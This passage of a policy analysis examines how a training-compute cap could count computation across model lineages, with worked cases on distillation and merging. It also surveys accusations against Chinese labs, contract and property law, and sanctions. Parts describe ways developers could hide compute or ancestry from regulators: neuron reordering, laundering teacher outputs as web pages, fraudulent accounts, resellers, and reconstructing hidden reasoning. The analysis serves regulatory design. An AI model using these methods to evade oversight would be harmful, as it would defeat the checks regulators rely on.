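Cases A and F are straightforward. An inspector can find the breach in Case A by tracing the checkpoint that the second stage started from. The laboratory in Case F keeps its five models because the rule never adds their compute together.

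The result in Case B depends on the European wording about merged parameters, under which the training of all four branches counts. The Commission doesn't say whether to count their shared base once or four times, but the total exceeds the cap either way. The same wording covers the many sites of a DiLoCo run, and the Commission normally treats the coordinator of such a collaboration as the provider. Under the American wording, the result in Case B would be open to argument.

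The two firms in Case E break the cap only if the count follows the checkpoint from one to the other. Under European law it would, since the second firm adds as much computation as the first and so becomes a provider. If the first firm had used 9×10^23 operations and the second 2.7×10^23, the model would still exceed the cap at 1.17×10^24, but the second firm would have added only 30 percent of the first firm's computation, so a cap that used the one-third rule would not cover it. Under a stricter cap without that threshold, the second firm would have to know the first firm's figure, so a seller of checkpoints would need to disclose it.

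Case G is the cost of strictness. The hospital's 10^20 FLOP makes no practical difference to a model that was already four times over the cap, yet any addition at all breaks the rule. There are three ways to spare the hospital:

- Exempt additions of up to a third of the original. This allows 1.3×10^24 of new training on the hospital's base model.
- Count only training after the cap takes effect. The hospital's total is then 10^20, but a developer could add nearly 10^24 to the same old model.
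- Exempt a fixed amount, such as MIRI's 10^23, and total all additions since the cap began. This leaves the hospital a thousandfold margin and limits what others can add.

The third option restricts disguised retraining the most, but it makes the hospital's permission depend on what earlier owners did to its copy. If they had already added 10^23 FLOP, the hospital could add nothing. It would need a record of every previous modification, which people who share models on sites like Hugging Face don't routinely keep.

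A per-model cap also burdens developers who keep one model up to date. Suppose a translation company trains a model with 8×10^23 FLOP and adds 3×10^22 every three months to teach it new terms. The seventh update would take the total to 1.01×10^24, so under a cap of 10^24 the company must stop. It may then train a replacement from scratch with another 8×10^23, nearly four times the computation of the seven updates, for little benefit over updating the old model. The drafters could allow small updates under a yearly limit, though a patient developer could use that allowance to keep improving a model.

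Per-model counting misses Cases C and D. In Case C the count includes the 10^22 FLOP that the developer used to generate training data but leaves out the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher, as the European Commission expressly permits. In Case D each model starts with its own pre-training run, so each has its own life cycle and its own total. A regulator might argue that distilling a model is a later stage in developing it, which would make the whole chain one model. That argument would fail because the Commission exempts the teacher's compute even when the teacher and the student are the same model. Adding more kinds of computation to the list wouldn't bring the earlier runs into the count either, since the first nine changed the parameters of models other than the last one.

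## Per-lineage counting

A per-lineage count covers the chain in Case D because it includes the compute used to train a model's ancestors, even ancestors that supplied only text. Two fairly complete proposals count this way.

### The count step by step

A developer who plans to train a model would work out the total like this:

1. List the planned run and the computation it needs.
2. Add every model that supplies starting parameters, including models that the developer merges or enlarges.
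3. Add every model that supplies outputs, which may be training text, probabilities to imitate or scores for reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each model on the list. Skip any run that is already there, and stop at a cut-off that the rule defines.
5. Add up the computation of every run on the list, plus the computation that went into writing or scoring training data.
6. Compare the total with the cap before training begins.

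If A(M) is the set of runs behind a model M, and c(r) is the computation of run r, then:

lineage total of M = Σ c(r), summed over the runs r in A(M)

Each run appears in the set once. A developer who passes on a model must therefore include the whole list of runs, with a name for each. Otherwise the next developer cannot tell which runs two parent models have in common and may count a shared base more than once.

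Step 5 includes data generation because it can take far more computation than training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on which Heim also worked. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

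In Case B, the list contains five runs, the base and the four branches, which total 2.1×10^24 FLOP. The rule allows each branch, which comes to 9×10^23 with its base, but forbids the merge. Merging even two branches would bring the total to 1.3×10^24. The violation therefore occurs at the averaging step, which equipment designed to detect large training runs would not detect. An inspector would have to compare the finished model's parameters with those of the branches.

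In Case D the totals grow with each generation (in units of 10^23 FLOP, with a cap of 10):

| Model in the chain | Training only | Training and writing data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 9 | 11 |
| Fourth | 12 | 15 |

In effect, the cap limits the total compute used by a whole family of models. The developer may divide 10^24 FLOP among as many generations as it likes, but judging by Busbridge and colleagues' evidence, it probably gains little by doing so.

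### Where the count stops

Almost everything in a training set has passed through a computer, so a count of the computation behind a run needs a cut-off. One of the two proposals, published online as a set of draft rules, counts every computation in a planned run's history back to September 2021, including the computation used for base models and for any models that may have written some of the training data. Text from before that date contains very little that a capable model wrote, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022.

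The same proposal has a safe harbour that frees the developer from any further accounting. It applies if every starting value in the computation is either random noise or data that the developer can prove existed before September 2021, joined together in random order. A dated archive of web pages would probably be enough proof. The random order seems intended to stop a developer from cutting a recent model's answers into single words, proving that each word existed before that date, and putting the words back in sequence.

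A developer could also exploit the safe harbour by having a powerful recent model pick out the best tenth of the old archive. All of the chosen text would predate the cut-off, yet the recent model would have shaped the training set. The safe harbour also disadvantages honest developers, because a model trained within it learns nothing about law, medicine or software that appeared after September 2021.

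The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, give example rules that cap training at 10^27 FLOP. The count starts from what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph, which contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a model's output. The graph runs back through the training, the data preparation and any earlier models that supplied data. It ends wherever a human has made a significant change to the input, instead of at a date. An earlier computation that could have had an influence counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had none.

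For a distilled model, Aguirre's total therefore includes the training of both student and teacher. For a fine-tuned model, it includes the base model's training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data. He also defines a total for each output, covering every model that contributed to it. This would count all four branches together for a developer in Case B who never merged them but put each question to all of them and kept the best answer. Erben and colleagues would not add the branches together here, because combining answers typically produces only abilities that at least one of the branches already has.

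Much depends on what counts as a significant human change. A journalist might rewrite half of an article that a model drafted, or only correct the spelling. A developer could exploit the uncertainty by paying people to touch up a teacher model's answers, though this would be expensive at scale. The distillation of DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 3 billion words. Just reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of full-time work. But a small team could edit a few thousand worked solutions in weeks.

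Aguirre's treatment of discarded models has a similar weakness. He leaves out trial models that people rejected on their own judgement. Suppose a developer tries 20 designs with 10^23 FLOP each and then trains the best one from scratch with 5×10^23. The finished model may be identical whether engineers or a program chose the design, but the total is 5×10^23 if engineers chose it and 2.5×10^24 if a program did. In the program's case, the trials belong to the causal graph, since a different result in any of them could have changed the choice.

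A date is much easier for an inspector to apply than a judgement about human editing, because the developer either has proof of a document's age or does not. The drawback grows each year, though, as more of what people want a model to know falls after the cut-off. A regulator could move the date forward, but every move would let in more text that recent models wrote.

### What belongs in the total

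Developers also disagree with regulators about which computation contributes to a model, and regulators disagree with their own advisers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, gives its position in its *Issue Brief* (2024). The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) is an earlier draft of the current guidelines and differs from them in several places.

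| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Commission draft | Commission final | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches | Left out | Work before the main run left out | Exploratory research and failed data experiments left out | Left out | Left out if people rejected them |
| Writing synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts unless public | Left out if reusable | Counts |
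| Teacher's training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Inaccuracy | Simplifications under 5% | Simplifications under 5% | Margin of 30% | Up to 20% of the total may go untracked | Not stated |

**Abandoned branches.** The Frontier Model Forum leaves abandoned branches out of the count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to research that advances the whole field. However, leaving them out lets a developer train several versions and count only the luckiest. For example, if a developer trains five copies with 3×10^23 FLOP each, from different random starting values, and continues only the best one up to 10^24, it uses 2.2×10^24 FLOP in total but reports 10^24.

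Keeping the best of several copies gains the developer little. Pistillo and Villalobos put the chance variation in loss at about 1 percent. The best of five copies should then have a loss about 1.2 percent below the average, which by their scaling law is worth about 8 percent more computation, while the developer has used 120 percent more. Exempting abandoned branches from a cap is therefore tolerable, as long as they stay abandoned. If the developer later resumes training from a branch's checkpoint, or trains another model on text the branch generated, the branch becomes an ancestor and its computation should count toward the total again.

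Another Frontier Model Forum recommendation would do more damage to per-lineage counting. When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one every six months. Regulators would have much less to read, but an unreported variant can still be the parent of a later model, and its training run would then be missing from the reports.

**Open models and data.** The European Commission's draft counted the computation used to generate synthetic data, regardless of who generated it. A developer who buys a dataset cannot know how many answers the seller discarded, so the draft allowed documented estimates. Three months later, the final guidelines exempted public data. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all synthetic data that another developer could reuse. They argue that such data resembles a dataset written by people, and that a rule should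 treat a firm that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. They also doubt that anyone could calculate the total. UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers, came from 17 different models, and many of their developers have not disclosed how much computation they used.

Their test is whether the computation depends on the current state of the model in training. Running a teacher to get its probabilities on its student's data therefore counts, but generating a file of finished answers does not. The test is sensible and easy to apply for their purpose, which is to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. It suits a cap poorly, because all the text in Case D is reusable and the whole chain would drop out of the total, even though a dataset's usefulness to other developers doesn't reduce what the student learns from it.

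For a model built from several others, Erben and colleagues would count a shared base once, as the list method does. For a mixture-of-experts model, however, they would by default count only the largest component model. In Case B, the developer would report 2.1×10^24 FLOP if it averaged the branches and 9×10^23 if it installed them side by side as experts. They acknowledge that a developer could hide computation this way and say that regulators might have to reconsider. The European Commission's draft, which added up the components of a mixture-of-experts model, is a better starting point for a cap.

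**Safety work.** If all computation counts, a developer close to the cap may cut back on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. That is a good reason to exempt safety training, but Erben and colleagues warn against an exemption because the techniques that make a model safer are hard to separate from those that make it more capable. Their study gives the example of Tülu 405B, an open model trained to prefer answers that a stronger model had rated as useful. This training took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the model's original training, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

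The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. This exemption is much safer because testing alone does not change the model's parameters. But if the developer later trains on the transcripts, the computation used to produce them should count toward the total.

Erben and colleagues compared the two usual ways of estimating training compute on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean. If one method gives 8×10^23 FLOP and the other 1.12×10^24, the mean is about 9.5×10^23, so the model would comply with a 10^24 FLOP cap even though one estimate exceeds it. A regulator enforcing a cap would do better to use the higher figure until the developer explains the difference.

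The same caution applies to the allowance for small operations, which developers may leave untracked if these make up less than 20 percent of the total. A developer who reports 10^24 could have used up to 1.25×10^24.

In a long lineage, honest errors partly cancel. If ten equal runs each have an independent error of 30 percent, the total is off by only about 10 percent. Deliberate errors don't cancel, because they are all underestimates. Some ancestors will have no published compute figure, so the rule needs a default for them. A low default would make secretive developers' models the most attractive teachers, so the default should be higher than the model's likely compute. Erben and colleagues describe how to check a guess by working backwards through the scaling laws from a model's test scores to its compute.

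There is also disagreement about how to count operations. The proposal with the September 2021 cut-off weights them by precision, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 standard FLOP and an 8-bit one as 1. A run of 9×10^23 16-bit operations then comes to 1.08×10^24 and exceeds a 10^24 cap. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission count all operations equally. Erben and colleagues also favor equal counting, because a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

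### What the rule forbids

The verdicts on the seven cases depend heavily on the cut-off. The table compares a count with no cut-off date, and so a complete ancestry, with one that starts on the day the cap takes effect:

| Case | Complete ancestry | Only computation since the cap began |
|---|---|---|
| A: four stages | 3.6×10^24, forbidden from the second stage | Same |
| B: four merged branches | 2.1×10^24, merge forbidden | Same |
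| C: student of an older teacher | 4.05×10^25, forbidden | 5.1×10^23, allowed |
| D: ten models in a chain | Forbidden from the fourth model, or the third with data writing | Same |
| E: two affiliated firms | 1.2×10^24, forbidden | Same |
| F: five unrelated models | 3×10^23 each, allowed if no training text came from large models | 3×10^23 each, allowed |
| G: hospital fine-tuning | 4.0001×10^24, forbidden | 10^20, allowed |

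Counting the complete ancestry catches all five evasions, but it also stops the hospital in Case G. A cut-off at September 2021 would give the same results for models like DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and took more than 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could lawfully fine-tune it, merge it or distill it into a smaller model. The drafters of a cap may want that for open-weight models above the limit, but it would still stop the hospital.

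The condition attached to Case F matters even for small training runs. Suppose a firm trains a translation model from scratch with 3×10^23 FLOP, on text it collected from the web this year. Some of that text was written by models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Each of those models counts as an ancestor, so the firm has broken the cap before it uses any compute of its own. It cannot clear itself by checking the pages, because no test reliably identifies the ones a model wrote, and both proposals require the firm to assume the worst when it is unsure.

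A higher cap does not remove the difficulty. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. If they averaged 3×10^25, a web crawl containing text from all of them would add 9×10^26 FLOP to a firm's total, leaving a tenth of Aguirre's cap for its own training. Nearly every developer would be in or near breach, so the regulator would in practice choose whom to punish.

Aguirre's definition also covers more than training data. If a coding assistant wrote part of the software that prepared the data, a different answer from the assistant could have changed the finished model, so the assistant's training is part of the graph unless an engineer significantly changed the code. Restricting step 3 to text, probabilities and scores that the model trains on would avoid this with little downside.

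A compute cap can prevent a company from fixing a dangerous model. Suppose a company trains a model up to a cap of 10^24 FLOP and then discovers that it gives instructions for making a nerve agent. Preference training in the same proportion as Tülu's would take about 10^19 FLOP, but any further training would break the cap, so the company could withdraw the model but not repair it. This is true of per-model caps too, but a per-lineage cap also prevents anyone from training a smaller model on the model's outputs.

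Sensible developers would stop short of the limit. A base model trained with 8×10^23 FLOP leaves room for 2×10^23 FLOP of later work, and each user who downloads it has that room separately, since one user's list of runs doesn't include another's. The proposal with the fixed date offers another remedy by raising its limits slightly every day. If the cap rose by 0.01 percent a day, the company with the dangerous model would gain 10^20 FLOP on the first day, enough for the repair. The daily rise is meant to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends, but it would also keep old models repairable.

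### Finding a hidden ancestor

A per-lineage cap needs a register that lists every model's compute and parents. Aguirre would have American companies register runs above 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of his cap. The same fraction of a 10^24 cap is 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft starts its own monitoring. Runs below the threshold would go unregistered, so a hundred runs just under it could add nearly a full cap's worth of compute to a lineage.

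An inspector who has both models' files can fairly easily expose an omitted parent that supplied parameters, because a fine-tuned copy stays close to its base. The developer could disguise the copy by reordering its neurons, which does not affect how the model works, but the matching methods that researchers use for merging models would reverse this.

If the parent supplied only text, the files show much less. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for the computation its developer declared. A distilled student would stand out in this way, but so would an honestly declared model with better training methods. Inspectors can therefore use the comparison to decide where to look, but not to prove a breach. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and an employee may be the best source on where a training set came from.

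### Exemptions and allowances

The most obvious fix is to ignore ancestors that contributed little, but measuring contribution by share of training data would exempt the wrong models. The teacher in Case C may have written only about 0.7 percent of its student's training tokens. A 1 percent exemption would exempt that student, even though it learns most of what makes it unusual from those tokens.

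An exemption based on knowledge works better. Text would create an ancestor if the developer generated, bought or selected it because a model wrote it, but not if the developer collected it from the web without choosing it for its source. This exempts the translation firm and still covers Case C. A developer could still evade the rule by publishing a teacher's answers under another name and then collecting them as ordinary web pages, but the inspector would at least have a deliberate act to look for.

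A second repair is to count only part of the teacher's computation toward the student's total. Erben and colleagues explain that no principled share exists, because even if someone measured how much a student improved through an outside model, there is no reliable way to convert that improvement into an amount of computation. Any share the rule fixed would be arbitrary, and the results would depend on it. For example, counting by share of tokens would add 0.7 percent of 4×10^25 FLOP, or 2.8×10^23 FLOP, to the student in Case C. Its total would be 7.9×10^23 FLOP, which the rule would allow.

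A fixed share also loses the chain in Case D. Suppose the rule charges a fraction s of each teacher's total, and every model takes c FLOP to train. The first model's training reaches the third as s × s, the fourth as s × s × s, and so on, so the total never passes:

c / (1 − s)

With c at 3×10^23 and s at one half, the counted total never exceeds 6×10^23, so the developer could continue the chain forever without reaching the cap. The chain would exceed the cap only if s were above 0.7, and at that point counting the teacher's compute in full would be hardly worse for anyone.

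The repair that fits the cases best is the fixed allowance that could spare the hospital under a per-model cap, extended to cover an older model's outputs as well as its parameters. A lineage made up entirely of new models would have the full 10^24 FLOP. A lineage that included an older model above the cap, through either its parameters or its outputs, would have a smaller budget for everything added since. If that budget were again 10^23, the results would be:

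| Training on older models | New computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case C: student of a 4×10^25 teacher | 5.1×10^23 | Forbidden |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's | 6×10^23 | Forbidden |
| A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | 10^21 | Allowed |
| Case G: hospital fine-tuning | 10^20 | Allowed |

The list of runs passes from one owner to the next, so several developers could not each add 10^23 to the same model in turn. The allowance limits how far anyone can improve an old model, but it does not stop the old model's abilities from spreading to small models, as the third row shows. The allowance would also need the exemption for text collected unknowingly, because otherwise almost any new model trained on recent web pages would fall under the smaller budget. The developer also has to know whether the older model was above the cap, which is hard to establish when another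 company owns the model and sells only its answers.

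## Distilling another developer's model

A developer who buys answers from a commercial model to train its own usually doesn't know how much computation the teacher took, as it would if it had trained the teacher itself. The companies that sell the strongest models rarely publish their training compute or list the earlier runs behind each release, and a per-lineage count needs both. The count also requires someone to know that one model learned from another, and there may be no one who knows this when the models belong to different companies.

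*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how requests reach American models. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter can use their own credentials, so the model's host may not know who sent a request. In China, resellers known as transfer stations sell access to blocked American models and mix distillation requests with ordinary ones. The host still sees every prompt, but a request for a worked coding problem looks the same whether the answer is for a programmer or a training set.

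A model's outputs can also be sold after it generates them. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, some transfer stations sell their users' prompts and answers as training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that developers have bought logs of Western models' conversations with legitimate users, who may only have wanted help with their code. The teacher's owner sees nothing unusual in these conversations, and the buyer may not know which model wrote the answers.

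### Accusations and findings

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to distill their models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use American models in this way. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures measure traffic that Anthropic judged to be distillation, not what the companies trained on.

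CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that, it says, would exceed the fine-tuning data behind DeepSeek-R1, about 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. A third is really 8 to 21 times as much, and the three companies did not take equal shares. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, gives Anthropic's count for each company. If every exchange was equally long, the shares are:

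| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | FLOP to train a 32-billion-parameter model on them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.6 billion | 3×10^20 to 7×10^20 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 31 to 82 billion | 6×10^21 to 1.6×10^22 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 118 to 314 billion | 2×10^22 to 6×10^22 |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than R1's own fine-tuning data. MiniMax's share is up to fifty times as large, but training on all of it would use only 6 percent of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

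In the best-known accusation, made on 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not replied publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). China's government had rejected similar accusations before.

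Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected that there was no evidence for the White House's claim. Others doubted it because Fable had come out only shortly before K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator as saying that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, though this is no better documented than the White House's claim.

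The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers. But those answers could have come from web pages, purchased logs or another model, and the result doesn't show that any came from Fable in particular.

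The documents that Reuters reviewed in November are better evidence of a different claim, that Chinese researchers use American models to develop their own. The review, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, covers more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In these documents, the researchers describe their own methods. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. A 2026 paper from the same university and the delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that program together.

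These papers show that the practice is common in China and has spread from universities to industry. They do not show how Moonshot trained K3. Some of the projects they describe are also tiny. Even if each of the 10,750 examples were 10,000 tokens long, training Qwen on them once would take about 5×10^19 FLOP, half as much as the hospital's fine-tuning in Case G.

American companies also distill other developers' models. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model.

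### How far behind without following

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Such a gap usually measures how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It does not measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

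ChinaTalk puts the gap at 6 to 7 months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work. The calculation takes Epoch AI's seven months and adds a figure from the think tank IFP, which reasons as follows:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones.
2. On the past relationship between compute and ability, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
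3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

Seven months plus 6.5 gives 13.5 months, a figure ChinaTalk attaches to a wider idea it calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. Besides distilling models, Chinese laboratories copy efficiency methods that American ones have proved, buy training datasets and practice environments months later at a lower price, read published research, and in some cases may steal secrets. IFP's 6.5 months covers distillation alone, and ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more.

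The size of the present gap is uncertain too. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, but American companies often hold their best models back for months. ChinaTalk estimates that this hides another two months of their lead, which would raise Epoch AI's average gap to nine months.

The third step is the weakest. Distillation could explain the difference between the 13 months predicted from compute and the seven that Epoch AI observes, but so could good engineering or published research. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories are more inventive with their compute, since richer laboratories can run more experiments. That is a fair point against the engineering explanation, but it doesn't show how much published research contributed.

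Nobody has measured the effect directly because, according to CNAS, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the developers have. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming, where distillation is probably easiest, but a company short of compute would also choose to work on those subjects.

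Estimates of distillation's importance vary with who makes them. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, claims that acting against both distillation and evasion of chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet makes some of China's strongest models. The six-month figure is a reasonable guess, but it isn't firm enough to write into a rule.

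### Charging the student for the teacher

A strict lineage count is unworkable for an outsider in the case of the Shanghai project, which took its examples from o1 and GPT-4o mini. If both models were derived from GPT-4o, as seems likely for o1, the count should include GPT-4o's training once, but only OpenAI knows which training runs the two models share.

Inkling could have ancestors that its developer, Thinking Machines, doesn't know about. If Moonshot used any of its alleged exchanges with Claude to train Kimi K2.5, Claude is also an ancestor of Inkling. Thinking Machines has no way to check this, so Inkling's lineage total would depend on an unresolved accusation against a company in another country.

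A fixed allowance for training on models above the cap would be easier to apply, because the regulator would need to know only that the teacher exceeded the cap, not by how much. The regulator could publish a list of commercial models that it presumes exceed the cap unless their owners prove otherwise. Anyone who trained on a listed model's outputs could use at most 10^23 FLOP for all new computation. This would still forbid some harmless work. For example, a firm that trains a translation model from scratch with 2×10^23 FLOP could not use a listed model to write a few thousand training sentences.

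The allowance would not stop the kind of distillation Anthropic describes if the student started from an existing open-weight model. By the table's figures, training a 32-billion-parameter student on even MiniMax's share would fit within 10^23 FLOP. The allowance limits students with large new training runs of their own, which is what a compute cap can reasonably do.

Inspectors could compare the developer's payments and access keys with the model seller's customer records. This check fails if the developer bought logs of the model's answers from someone else, so the rule would also have to make data sellers record which model wrote each answer. A seller who bought the logs from a transfer station might not know.

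### Contracts and property law

AI companies already forbid some distillation by contract. OpenAI's terms bar users from using its output to develop competing models, according to the newsletter aicopyright, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that such a ban binds the customer who accepted the terms but not someone who buys the output second-hand. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the companies accused of distillation presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the penalty was trivial compared with the gain.

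A more basic problem with using contracts to enforce a compute cap is that the model's owner can waive them. OpenAI sells its customers tools for distilling its models, and a customer who uses them to train a student on a teacher above the cap breaks no contract. A hobbyist who trains a tiny competing chatbot without permission does break one, because the terms protect the seller's business and don't refer to compute.

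Property law gives the owner little more. American copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect text written by a model. Trade-secret law protects information its owner keeps secret, and a company that sells answers to the public has not kept them secret. Tiwari thinks *Compulife v. Newman* might support a trade-secret claim. In that case, a competitor had used a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court accepted that collecting public data on a scale only a program could manage might be improper. Sokhansanj thinks a claim against distillation would very probably fail, because *Compulife* also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code, while a distiller gets the kind of answers any customer could get. Tiwari concedes that a paying customer has express permission to ask questions.

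Computer-misuse law is more promising in some cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, forbids unauthorised access. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose has generally not violated the Act. Sokhansanj argues that the Act could still cover a developer who returned under false names after the provider had cut it off. The offence would be getting around the block, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that any model learned from the answers. A conviction would also not establish how much compute was used to train the student model.

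Chinese officials deny that distillation is improper in itself. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments, according to the Reuters report. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls the American position a double standard, noting that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from OpenAI's models. Its example of Cursor, an American coding tool, is weaker, because Cursor built its Composer 2 model by continuing to train the open parameters of Kimi K2.5 rather than by distillation.

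American officials accept much of this. Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open models and objects to doing it covertly on an industrial scale. The two governments are therefore arguing mainly about whether the distiller has permission. A compute cap raises a separate problem, because a student model gains as much from answers its developer bought openly as from answers obtained through false accounts. Since distillation is normal practice, there is good reason not to treat it as theft, but a cap that ignored it would leave a large gap.

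### Sanctions and duties on the seller

Governments can punish foreign companies without relying on property law. IAPS suggests putting offenders on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named on it. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not currently treat a model's answers as a controlled item, so listing a company might not stop American providers from serving it. CNAS therefore proposes an emergency order that would forbid Americans to supply AI services to designated Chinese developers and put full financial sanctions on the resellers. The developers would also face full sanctions if they did not stop.

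Congress has two bills, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act, which were both still in committee when Tiwari wrote about them. Both cover only foreign offenders, so neither would apply to an American company that distilled another American company's model. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States uses distillation accusations to contain Chinese developers. Sanctions also require a government to attribute the distillation to a particular company, and the K3 dispute shows how hard it is for anyone else to check that judgement.

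The seller of a teacher model is better placed to act, because it knows the model's compute and can see the requests it serves directly. A rule could require the seller to verify customers, investigate unusual volumes and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already hide the full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

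Those are the companies' own figures, and there are ways around the measures. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly by learning from the reconstructions. In programming, the useful part is often the sequence of edits and tests, which the customer has to see because the work happens on the customer's machine. Toner warns that many stricter checks would flag legitimate activity by mistake, making American services harder to use.

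RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of student models. Prices support this. The R1 distillation needed about 4 billion tokens. At the price Fudan University gives for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens, that would cost about $14,000. At ten times that price, it would cost $140,000, still far below the roughly $1 million cost of a 10^24 run. RAND concludes that governments might need broader policy tools as well.

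Duties on sellers also don't restrict distillation from open-weight models. Once Moonshot releases K3's parameters, anyone with enough chips can generate answers from the model without an account, so a regulator has no customer records to request.

### A cap in one country

Suppose one country caps training at 10^24 FLOP and another does not. A developer in the first country can buy answers from a 4×10^25 model in the second and train a student at home with 5×10^23. This is Case C with a foreign teacher. The home regulator can inspect the student's training but can't make the foreign company disclose its compute or hand over its customer records, so the developer's payments might be the only evidence.

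The cap's effect then depends on where the strongest models are. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, so student models in the capped country would tend to trail their foreign teachers and improve as the teachers did. If the leading laboratories are all in the capped country, the cap slows progress on the models that everyone else learns from. If they are abroad, the cap mostly leaves domestic developers following foreign ones.

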